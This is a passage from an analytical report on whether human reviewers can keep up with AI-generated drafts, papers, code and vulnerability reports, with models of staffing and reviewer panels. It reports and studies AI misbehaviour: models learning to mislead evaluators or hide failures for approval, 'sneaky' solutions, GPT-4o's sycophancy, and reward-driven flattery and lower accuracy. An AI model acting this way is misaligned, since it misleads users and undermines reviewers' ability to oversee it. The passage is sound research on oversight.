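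Of the three results, the one on programs is the most likely to apply elsewhere, because its reward matched what reviewers did, most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the experiment was well controlled. However, it used only ten students and a model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the coding models of 2026. A current model would solve far more of the puzzles, but it might also be better at hiding its failures on the rest.

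In *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), Fluri and several other researchers later argued more broadly that many studies of deception, sycophancy and similar failings in AI read too much into a model's behaviour, because their concepts are ambiguous, their datasets are fragile and they rarely intervene on the supposed cause. Unlike much of this field, Wen and colleagues did intervene, by changing the reward, but their study's weakness was in the conditions they held fixed.

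### Correct answers that are hard to check

Reviewers can also get worse at catching errors when a model isn't trained for approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, as it solved the same problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible.

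Researchers at OpenAI asked 75 contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds each and collected almost 16,000 judgments. Each contractor saw a balance of right and wrong solutions and worked for at most four hours, to limit the effects of practice and tiredness. The contractors judged solutions from the trained model less accurately and more slowly than solutions from the same model before training. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where reviewers are most needed.

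No one's approval had influenced the model, so this isn't adaptation. If a news desk's reviewers struggle with a new model, their earlier verdicts may therefore not be the cause. The result also seems to conflict with Wen's control, in which training for correctness did little harm. But Kirchner and colleagues measured accuracy over right and wrong solutions together, and that figure can fall when people reject correct solutions because they are unreadable. This would raise the false alarm rate without changing the miss rate. The two studies also used different tasks, and a program has to follow a strict form that a written solution doesn't.

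To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues added a second, much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model then wrote solutions in two roles, earning reward when the verifier rated them as likely to be correct. In the helpful role the solutions also had to be correct, and in the sneaky role they had to be wrong. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeated.

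Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them more accurately and quickly. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's solutions and correct much more often, though still less often than those of the model trained on correctness alone. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. The verifier also became harder to fool. It worked best with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the large model's computing power. A smaller verifier made training unstable, and one the same size as the large model never became robust.

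Rewarding the model partly for approval did no harm in this experiment, because a convincing solution in the helpful role also had to be correct. The method needs a known right answer to every training problem, which is easy to supply for primary-school maths but hard for news.

Early sneaky solutions were full of obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single wrong step, such as a sentence mistranslated into an equation. People caught fewer of them as the rounds went on, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this finding comes from a pilot that may be flawed. Only ten contractors judged the solutions, with a minute for each, and they saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice should have made them better, so it can't explain the decline, but boredom or fatigue could. The examples suggest that the flaws became subtler, but it is uncertain how much harder they were for people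 to catch.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll doubt that Wen's experiment reveals much about standard training on annotators' ratings, but they agree that optimising for users' feedback has already given models in real products an incentive to mislead. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

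The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of being useful to them. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply, along with changes to the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

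Before the release, OpenAI's usual automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's experts who spent time talking to the model reported that it "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time, and none of the tests that could have stopped the release measured it. Managers released the model on the basis of the favourable numbers, despite the experts' unease.

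The user trial results were a poor check on this change. OpenAI says its trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and it had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please people would be expected to pass such a trial whether or not its answers had improved. The experts' impressions were vague, but they were better evidence than they seemed because they did not depend on user feedback. OpenAI later said the launch was the wrong decision and promised to let such impressions block a release even when user trials look good.

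Staff noticed the problem within two days of watching how people used the new version. A flattering reply is hard for a single user to fault, but flattery is much easier to recognise when it recurs across many conversations. This somewhat supports the view, which Cursor's engineers hold about their coding model, that real use exposes attempts to game a reward. However, a large audience may never notice a pattern of invented sources, because these differ from one story to the next, while a sycophantic tone repeats.

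The incident shows that user approval can push a model in a direction its developers didn't want and get it through their checks. It is unclear how much of the push came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, published no separate figures for each change, and described its explanation as an early assessment. The incident also provides no direct measure of the share of errors reviewers miss, because the users were rating conversations they had already had and no one counted the errors they overlooked.

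### Hearts and thumbs at Meta

Meta has published more detail about a similar reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of a model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety. Two of them also had a reward for predicted hearts, small in one and larger in the other.

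In a live trial with at least a million prompts for each version, the small reward produced 9.7% more hearts and the larger one 28% more. The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger reward, so Han and colleagues prefer the smaller one. The scores came from other reward models, so they don't prove that the answers contained more errors.

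Heavy optimisation for hearts also led the model to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The reward model sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals, because users seldom like being refused. Filtering the training data hardly helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on the development of another set of Meta chatbots, goes further and judges this kind of reward unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed a clarifying question rather than to the question itself, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. They also gave it at the end of a conversation, where compliments are common, and rated some uses of the chatbot more generously than others. The reward model could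 therefore score well by identifying the type of conversation, without assessing the quality of the reply.

Cursor's reward had the opposite fault and trained its coding model to ask too many clarifying questions. How the reward distorts behaviour evidently depends on when and why people react, which developers may not know before training. After one failed experiment, the Meta team stopped using the thumbs as a direct reward and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. Users' approval still influences which replies the model learns from, but the other scores are meant to counterbalance it.

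Farewells and flattery are easy to recognise once somebody looks for them. We know about incidents like these only because somebody noticed a failure, so they are a biased sample of the effects of training on approval. They show that models optimise for users' reactions in unwanted ways. To study errors that people don't notice, researchers have to plant errors themselves or check a model's claims one at a time.

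### Training models to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did check the models' claims in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In their experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and stated their opinions before and after. The researchers used over 56,000 of the conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would move someone's opinion. In later conversations, a model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model selected the one to send. This method selected replies for persuasiveness rather than approval, without retraining the model that wrote them.

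With open-source models, choosing replies this way moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Other models, trained to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, did not become reliably more persuasive, but their accuracy rose by 4.9 points. An AI model with web search rated the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

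In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten divisive issues. A small model trained to imitate persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the same model without that training. Training it further to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added only 0.03 standard deviations, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

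The studies may disagree for several reasons. Dalmiere and colleagues used single texts, while the British participants had conversations, which are more persuasive. Dalmiere's team had first trained their model on conspiracy websites because it otherwise refused to write persuasively, so training it to imitate ordinary arguments may have repaired some of the damage. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text in their study, so their measure may not have been very sensitive. Training on people's reactions evidently doesn't always make a model more convincing. The British study is far larger and its reward model had much more data, so it is the better guide to what a well-equipped developer could achieve.

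It also suggests that accuracy fell because the models made more factual claims. The most persuasive conversations contained many such claims, and the models that made the most tended to be wrong more often. False claims don't seem to have been more persuasive in themselves. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but didn't change more minds.

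A model can thus be rewarded for answers that contain more errors without being rewarded for hiding them. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one. The study didn't measure a miss rate, because the participants weren't trying to catch errors. But a reviewer who tried to check every claim in nine minutes, the average length of these conversations, would have 24 seconds per claim instead of about a minute and a half.

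## What journals, code projects and newsrooms have recorded

At journals and open-source projects, reviewers' verdicts seldom go straight into a model's training, so adaptation mostly happens through the people who use the AI. This adaptation is easy to confuse with two other effects of AI: reviewers receive more drafts, and some signs of effort become less reliable. For example, a well-written application no longer shows that somebody took trouble over it.

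Most of the records below show an increase in the amount of material to review, and several show a weakening of the signals reviewers rely on. Only one documents drafts changing in response to reviewers, and in that case the change made errors easier to see. None establishes how many errors were actually present, so we can't calculate the share that reviewers missed.

### Nearly 7,000 papers at one journal

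In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 referee reports from January 2021 to February 2026 at *Organization Science*, a journal they help edit. They used Pangram, a commercial program, to estimate how much of each text was AI-written, from 0 to 100%. For most submissions, they scored only the abstract. They also scored 230 full manuscripts and found that papers with AI-heavy abstracts were usually AI-heavy overall, though individual papers varied a lot.

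Submissions were 42% higher in January 2024 to November 2025 than in January 2022 to November 2023. ChatGPT was already available for the last year of the earlier period, so the full effect of AI could be larger. The number of papers with little or no AI writing fell, so papers with more of it account for the whole increase. Incentives also seem to matter. Some business schools had published more in a well-known list of journals after a ranking based on that list appeared in 2005. After ChatGPT's release, AI-assisted submissions from these schools grew faster than those from similar schools that had not responded to the ranking.

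The writing became harder to read. On a standard readability score based on word and sentence length, the average abstract in January 2026 was 1.28 standard deviations below the January 2021 average. This is consistent with the earlier point about smooth AI prose, since a text full of long words can still lack the clumsiness that would make an editor suspicious. Abstracts with more AI writing also hedged less and gave more specific details.

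The editors did not reward these papers. The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Most of the filtering happened before papers reached referees. Among papers that went to referees and got a decision, 23% of the lowest group and 15% of the highest received an invitation to revise. The second figure represents only 15 papers.

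This is evidence against the simple claim that AI prose fools editors. It is weaker evidence that AI makes papers worse, because the link between AI writing and rejection disappeared when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author. People with weak papers may just rely on AI more. Rejection is also an imperfect measure of whether a paper is flawed, so the table can't show how many flawed papers got past editors.

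Pangram's makers trained it to avoid accusing human writers, which makes it miss more AI text. In an independent test, it wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand human texts and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of AI texts, depending on the model that wrote them. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to detect. Pangram classed nearly all submissions from before ChatGPT as human, which suggests that false accusations are rare.

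The bigger limit is that Pangram scores only prose. If an AI ran a faulty analysis and the researcher then described it in their own words, the paper would score close to zero. The editors used AI to code, outline and find phrasing for their own article, which scored 8.8% after they revised it heavily. An author who knows that AI-heavy papers fare badly could also rewrite only the abstract, which in these data would look the same as careful work with a little AI help.

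Referees use AI too, and by early 2026 more than 30% of their reports contained some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reports on the same paper, allowing for each referee's habits, and found that those with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data. An author who revises in response to such a report may end up with a better-defended theory and the same mistakes in the data. That would be the harmful kind of adaptation, but the study didn't compare successive versions of papers, so nobody knows whether it happened. AI-written reports had no measurable effect on editors' decisions, possibly because editors ignored them.

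Of 412 rejected papers in the highest AI group, 1.9% later appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8% of those in the lowest group. The 1.9% amounts to about eight papers, none of them in a selective journal. The difference could arise because authors in the highest group resubmitted more persistently or chose less demanding journals. Most of these authors had received no referees' reports from *Organization Science*, so they had little to adapt to.

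### Preprints and conferences

arXiv is a free server on which researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen the papers but do not referee them. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and called the limit a stopgap.

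Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. The total might have been higher without the cap, but moderators had no fewer submissions to handle in its first month.

Submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have jumped in a similar way. Each of its two previous editions drew about 800, and in November 2026 the public list for the 2027 edition had 1,665. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which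 an author explains the work. The video is meant to show that the author understands the proof, since a finished proof no longer shows this.

Submissions grew more slowly at the journal *Management Science*, rising by 22% from 4,710 in 2024 to 5,735 in 2025 (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026, *Fighting Fire with Fire*). All these counts measure only volume, so they can't show whether anyone shaped a paper around earlier verdicts.

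Reviewers at large conferences use AI heavily. Pangram ran its AI-text detector on about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and classed 21% as entirely AI-written (Naddaf, *Nature*, 2025). The company sells the detector, but false positives are unlikely to explain much of that figure. Even if the detector wrongly flagged one human-written review in a thousand, fewer than 80 of the roughly 16,000 flagged reviews would be errors.

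Invented references are among the few errors that can be counted after reviewers miss them, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. GPTZero, another company that sells AI detection, examined more than 4,800 papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference and reported at least 100 invented references, spread across about 1% of the papers. Several referees had approved each of those papers. In biomedicine, a Columbia University analysis found invented references in about one paper in 277 in early 2026, according to Particle News. The two analyses used different methods, so their rates don't show which field is more careful.

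An invented reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong, but it does show that neither the authors nor the referees looked up the source. Referees rarely check references, although it takes only a minute. The counts of papers with invented references don't give a miss rate, because nobody has published how many such papers referees rejected. They also aren't evidence of adaptation, since models invented references long before any referee overlooked one.

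arXiv now suspends authors for a year if a paper contains what its scientific director calls "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to CERN Courier (2026). Examples include invented references and notes that the model left in the text. Such a rule should make these traces rarer. Some authors will comply by checking their papers properly. Others can run a reference checker, delete the stray notes and submit the rest unread, and moderators would then have lost their easiest warning sign. This would be adaptation in response to a rule, though no record yet shows it happening.

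### Pull requests at DataFusion

Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, according to *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours.

Lamb, who reviews code for the project, says that opening a pull request used to take real effort, which showed that the author cared about the project, and reviewers felt they owed that person a careful reading. Now a short prompt to a coding agent is enough, so a pull request no longer shows that its author cares. Lamb still sees a lot of AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom rather than the cause. Human programmers make the same mistakes, but they made them more slowly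 before they had coding agents.

Lamb also thinks some maintainers now approve changes because another AI agent has approved them, and that the code has suffered. This is an experienced reviewer's impression, and Lamb gives no count. In response, Lamb now checks approved changes before anyone merges them and asks for revisions much more often.

Those revisions are the clearest adaptation in any of these records. In one case, Lamb asked an author to read the long comments in a submission and put them in their own words, and after a few rounds the change had shrunk from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another submission began with more than 1,200 changed lines of tests and code and ended with 191, which made it clear what the change did. Reviewers' verdicts shaped the later drafts, which became easier to check. The authors had to produce code a person could follow, since Lamb wasn't rewarding code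 for looking plausible. But these revisions were all made within single pull requests, and Lamb doesn't report whether the same authors' next submissions were clearer.

A series of patches to one part of the engine is more worrying. Various authors each added a special case to make a particular query work, and each patch introduced bugs that gave wrong results elsewhere. A reviewer who considered only that query could reasonably have approved any of them. The maintainers stopped taking these patches and are working on a general design. Selection for approval could produce patches like these, which work where reviewers look and fail elsewhere. But so could several people each fixing the nearest symptom, and Lamb doesn't say that earlier approvals led to the later patches.

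### Vulnerability reports at curl

curl is a widely used program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Outsiders send in reports of suspected vulnerabilities, and maintainers decide which ones are real. In September 2025 a security team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Stenberg leads the project. Many AI-written reports at the time were fiction, describing functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. The project had been paying for valid reports, and it closed that scheme on 1 February 2026.

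The invented reports then almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) writes that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, as in the years before AI. Better AI tools are probably the main reason, since maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. Ending the payments may also have driven away people who were only after money. By October, the project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all with some AI involvement. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) called them typically accurate, "even if much too wordy".

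Better reports have made the maintainers' job harder. Stenberg writes in the slides for the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing a report takes hours or days, and that good ones take longer. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but has to study a working demonstration of an obscure fault. In mid-October about ten reports a day came in for several days in a row, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. In terms of the capacity limit described earlier, both the number of drafts and the time each one needs have gone up.

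The latest batch shows what the remaining errors look like. On 5 November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Following the completely wrong report's advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, though most misjudged how serious it was. The maintainers had recently adopted a stricter standard for calling something a vulnerability, so the 11% they confirmed isn't directly comparable with the 15 to 16% from the spring.

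Errors in reports to curl have shifted from whether a fault exists, which a maintainer can test by running code, to how much it matters, which takes judgment. Selection by approval would push errors in that direction, but so would ordinary improvement in the models, and Stenberg notes that human reporters also misjudge severity. No one has shown that rejected reports influenced later ones. The records also contain little evidence about errors the maintainers missed, because they cover the ones the maintainers caught.

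Some missed errors surface quickly. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, reports that when the curl project announces a vulnerability and its fix, people immediately use AI tools to search the fix for omissions and the rest of the code for similar faults. Newspapers have no comparable group of people checking their stories with AI tools.

### Invented books and an invented wedding

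In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist but were credited to real novelists. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list and admitted not checking the result. The list came in a supplement from King Features, an outside company. A spokesman for the newspaper's owner told the news site 404 Media that the newspaper's editors did not review such supplements because they assumed the supplier had. The newspaper was relying on a check that nobody made. The case therefore does not show how well an attentive editor would have done, although looking up a few titles would have been enough to expose the problem.

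The same month, *Wired* published a feature about couples who marry inside video games, by a freelancer using the name Margaux Blanchard. This story did have an editor. *How WIRED Got Rolled by an AI Freelancer* (2025), the magazine's own account, says that the pitch seemed ideal and that the editor became suspicious only after publication, when the writer could not supply ordinary payment details. Two AI detectors then classified the text as human-written, but closer reading and further correspondence convinced the magazine that the story was an AI fabrication. *Wired* had skipped both the full fact-check and the second edit by a senior colleague that a new contributor's work should normally get.

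An editor reading only the text had little chance of spotting this, because a writer can describe an invented bride as vividly as a real one. The pitch suited the magazine well, but any competent freelancer tailors a pitch, and nothing suggests that this one had learned from earlier rejections what *Wired* would accept. Both newsroom cases are errors that got past review, with no sign of adaptation.

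### What it takes to show a weaker signal, or adaptation

The best measurement of a weakened signal comes from hiring. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* summarises a 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters on a freelancing site. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, an increase of about half. But the correlation between how well a letter suited the job and whether the employer called back fell by 51%, and employers relied more on applicants' work history.

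None of the editorial records measures a signal so directly. This is how they compare:

| Record | More drafts | Weaker signal | Verdicts changed later drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Organization Science* | Yes | Not evident, as editors rejected AI-heavy papers more often | Not measured |
| arXiv | Yes | Not measured | No evidence |
| STOC 2027 | Yes | The committee thinks so | No evidence |
| DataFusion | Yes | Yes, effort | Yes, towards clearer code |
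| curl | Yes | Yes, polish | No evidence |
| Newsroom cases | Not measured | Possibly, a fitting pitch | No evidence |

The last column lacks evidence partly because few people have looked for it. Journals hold every version of a revised paper and the referee reports that prompted the revision. Experts with no time limit could check the first and last versions of a sample of papers for errors that no referee had mentioned. Revision that removed the errors referees raised but left the others, or added new ones, would be the harmful kind of adaptation. No journal seems to have published such a comparison.

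### Do limits on submissions help?

Limits are the most common response to the extra volume, but so far they have done little to reduce the total load. Submissions to arXiv reached a record in the first month of its cap. Submissions to STOC doubled despite its limit of five papers. DataFusion allows contributors who can't change the shared code directly at most three open pull requests at a time, and its backlog was still growing in December. The load might have grown faster without these limits, but nobody has a comparison to show by how much.

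This is partly because a limit per person doesn't limit the total number of submissions. About 21,100 people submitting two papers each would match arXiv's record month. Limits work best against a few very prolific accounts, such as the one that sent DataFusion 12 changes in an evening. They do much less when the growth comes from newcomers, and the number of first-time contributors to DataFusion had tripled.

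A monthly allowance renews whether or not reviewers have kept up, whereas a limit on open drafts slows an author down when reviewers fall behind, because the author's next submission has to wait for progress on earlier ones. DataFusion and curl both limit open drafts, and curl cut its limit to two open pull requests per contributor in October. arXiv combines a monthly allowance with a limit of three active submissions per submitter. Lamb sees a further benefit in DataFusion's limit, because authors have to choose which of their changes matter most and explain why.

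Curl can't limit how many vulnerability reports each person sends, because a real vulnerability is dangerous no matter who found it or how many others they have reported. Since 26 October it has asked people to file minor reports in public, where anyone can help to assess them. Stenberg expects this to spread the work among more people but not to reduce the work per report, and he accepts that attackers will see some flaws slightly sooner.

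The one large improvement on record came when DataFusion changed where its automatic tests run. The project used to test every submission on its foundation's computers, and on some days in the autumn the tests took more than seven hours to start. Contributors now run the tests on their own computing allowance, and the waits are down to minutes. This freed up machines, but the shortage is of people who understand the code.

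Limits on attempts could reduce the errors that get through when an author keeps trying until they get a lenient reviewer. In the earlier example of a flawed paper, a limit of two attempts instead of five would cut its chance of getting through from 67% to 36%. But an author can still take the same paper to another journal. Having fewer attempts also gives authors a reason to put more work into each one, which could mean better research or better-hidden flaws.

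arXiv's rules burden some researchers more than others. Its cap applies to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns, which someone working alone can't do. Avasthi (2026) notes that rejected papers count towards the cap, so a moderator's mistake can use up half of an author's monthly allowance. Avasthi also complains that the rate at which science enters the record now depends on how much time moderators have, regardless of how much good work researchers are doing. Since January, first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). An endorsement is harder to get for a researcher with no contacts than for a student with a well-connected supervisor.

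Gartenberg and colleagues suggest another kind of limit, a fee that rises with the number of papers an author has under review at once. They would want to protect researchers with little money, and they worry about charging people more for producing a lot of good work. They oppose automatically rejecting papers based on an AI detector's score.

*Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) describes how moderators of AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history, sometimes ban real people they have mistaken for bots. Users also accuse one another, often people who are still learning English or have disabilities. One of the accused was a famous historian who had contributed to the forum for years.

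## Whether adding reviewers restores control

An organisation that can't reduce the number of drafts can add reviewers. They can divide the drafts so that each one gets more time, which helps catch errors that a hurried reader overlooks. Alternatively, several reviewers can judge the same draft, which helps when one misses an error that another would notice. Neither approach helps with errors that no reader could find in the text.

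### More time for each draft

Under the detection law, a reviewer who spends *t* minutes on a draft misses an error in it with probability e^(−*t*/κ), where κ is the mean time it takes to find one. Holding the miss rate at *m* therefore takes κ ln(1/*m*) minutes per draft. If *V* drafts arrive each day and a reviewer works *T* minutes, the number of reviewers needed is

$$N = \frac{V\,\kappa\,\ln(1/m)}{T}$$

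To keep the miss rate constant, the number of reviewers has to grow in proportion to *V* × κ, the number of drafts times the time it takes to find an error. If κ is five minutes, one reviewer working a 480-minute day can spend ten minutes on each of 48 drafts and miss 14% of the errors, so 192 drafts require four reviewers. If the AI then adapts in a way that doubles κ, the desk needs eight reviewers to keep the miss rate at 14%. With four, it will miss 37%.

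Even if the miss rate stays constant, the number of published errors rises with the number of drafts. If a tenth of drafts are wrong, the four reviewers together let through 2.6 errors a day, compared with 0.65 for the single reviewer with 48 drafts. Keeping the total at 0.65 would take nearly seven reviewers, each spending about 17 minutes per draft.

Adaptation can raise the staffing needed even when the number of drafts stays the same. At the imaginary news desk, the miss rate rose from 22% to 48% and then 65% as the AI copied approved drafts over two rounds. If visible and buried errors both follow the detection law, bringing the miss rate back to 22% takes about three times the original reading time after one round and about four times after two. But the requirement levels off, because with four times the original reading time, reviewers would miss 24% of errors even if every remaining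 error were buried.

This holds only if reviewers can find a buried error when they read for long enough. If the text of an invented interview contains no clue that it is invented, κ is infinite and no number of reviewers is enough.

### Hiring against a growing load

Suppose the total work of reviewing grows by a fraction *g* each year, and an organisation starts with *s* times the capacity it needs. If it hires nobody, the work overtakes its capacity after *t* years, when (1 + *g*)^*t* = *s*. That gives

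$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Doubling the staff doubles *s*, which adds ln 2/ln(1 + *g*) years. If the work grows by 30% a year, as in an example from Naito, this adds 2.6 years. At that rate, a permanent 95% cut in the work would add only 11.4 years. At arXiv's recent growth rate, doubling the number of moderators would add about two years.

Steady hiring helps more than a single round of it, but not indefinitely. If the organisation adds a fraction *a* of its original capacity every year, the overload comes when

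$$(1+g)^t = s\,(1 + a t)$$

If a team adds the same number of reviewers each year, its capacity grows by a fixed amount while its workload compounds, so the workload must eventually exceed capacity. For example, a team that can handle 50% more work than it has now, with work growing by 30% a year, would be overloaded after about a year and a half without hiring. Adding a fifth of its original size every year would postpone this to about three and a half years.

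Reviewers become overloaded just as fast when drafts take longer to review as when there are more of them. If the number of drafts grows by 20% a year and the time each one needs grows by 10%, the total work grows by 32%.

Hiring keeps up if reviewing capacity also compounds at a rate of at least *g*. Naito thinks this would require the reviewing workforce to grow as fast as AI-assisted output. The assumption that hiring is linear matters a great deal, and Naito didn't estimate it from any institution's records. It may be too pessimistic for journals, because authors also serve as referees. If submissions grow because there are more authors, the supply of referees can grow with them. The supply falls behind when the same authors write more papers, which seems to be happening. Naito cites an analysis of more than two million preprints in which researchers who adopted language models increased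 their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. A journal could respond by asking authors to referee in proportion to what they submit, though it would still have to make sure they read the papers.

Some organisations also control how much work arrives. Naito gives the example of a hospital whose own staff use AI for diagnosis, where the workload depends on the number of patients. Similarly, a newsroom editor decides how many AI drafts to commission. Hiring reviewers can work well there if the editor doesn't use each new reviewer as a reason to commission more. Hiring works badly at institutions that have to accept whatever outsiders send. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and no office can train examiners that quickly.

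### More opinions on each draft

Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of errors, and a draft takes effect only if every reviewer approves it. If their misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance of another's, the probability that all *n* reviewers miss an error is 0.3^*n*, or 2.7% for three reviewers.

Now suppose that 20% of errors are in a blind spot that all the reviewers share, and that each reviewer misses 12.5% of the other errors. One reviewer still misses 30%, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. In general, if a share *b* of errors is in the blind spot and each reviewer misses a share *r* of the rest, a panel misses

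$$b + (1-b)\,r^n$$

If 20% of an AI system's errors fall in a blind spot that all reviewers share, and three reviewers together catch the rest, a hundred reviewers would still miss that 20%. If the system adapts so that 80% of its errors fall in the blind spot, a panel of any size will miss at least 80%.

| Errors in a shared blind spot | One reviewer misses | Three reviewers miss | Minimum for any panel |
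|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.7% | 0% |
| 20% | 30% | 20.2% | 20% |
| 80% | 82.5% | 80.04% | 80% |

An organisation can't tell the first two rows apart from one reviewer's record, so it could hire two more reviewers expecting a miss rate of 3% and get 20%.

Panels also stop more sound drafts. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of them, a panel of three rejects 14%, which at the news desk means 128 sound drafts a day instead of 45. Publishing whatever two out of three reviewers approve would reduce the false alarm rate to below 1%. But when a fifth of errors are in the blind spot, the panel would then miss 23% of errors instead of 20%, losing about a third of the benefit of adding the second and third reviewers.

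Under the detection law, splitting a fixed amount of review time among more people doesn't catch more errors. Three independent readings of *t*/3 minutes each will all miss an error with probability (e^(−*t*/3κ))³ = e^(−*t*/κ), the same as one reading of *t* minutes. If reviewers need time to understand a draft before they notice much, three short readings are worse than one long one. They can be better if the reviewers know about different things. To show that a second opinion is valuable in itself, an experiment would have to compare two reviewers with one who has twice as long as each of them.

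A panel's advantage can also disappear once the AI learns from its verdicts. Suppose the news desk has 100 wrong drafts a day, 20 of them in the shared blind spot, and the developer retrains the AI to copy approved drafts, as before. If we ignore false alarms, the number of escaped errors changes as follows.

| Escaped errors a day | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 30 | 20 |
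| After one round, if the AI cannot get the drafts right | 71 | 99 |
| After one round, if the AI can get them right | 23 | 22 |

The panel removes nearly every error outside the blind spot from the drafts that the AI copies. If the AI can't do the work properly, nearly all its wrong drafts then have errors that the panel can't catch. The desk with one reviewer reaches almost the same point a round later, when 95 errors escape, so the panel mainly speeds up the change. If the AI can do the work properly, the panel does no harm, but its advantage over the single reviewer shrinks from ten errors a day to one. These results assume perfect copying and an unchanging blind spot, so real changes would probably be slower.

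### Panels and repeated submissions

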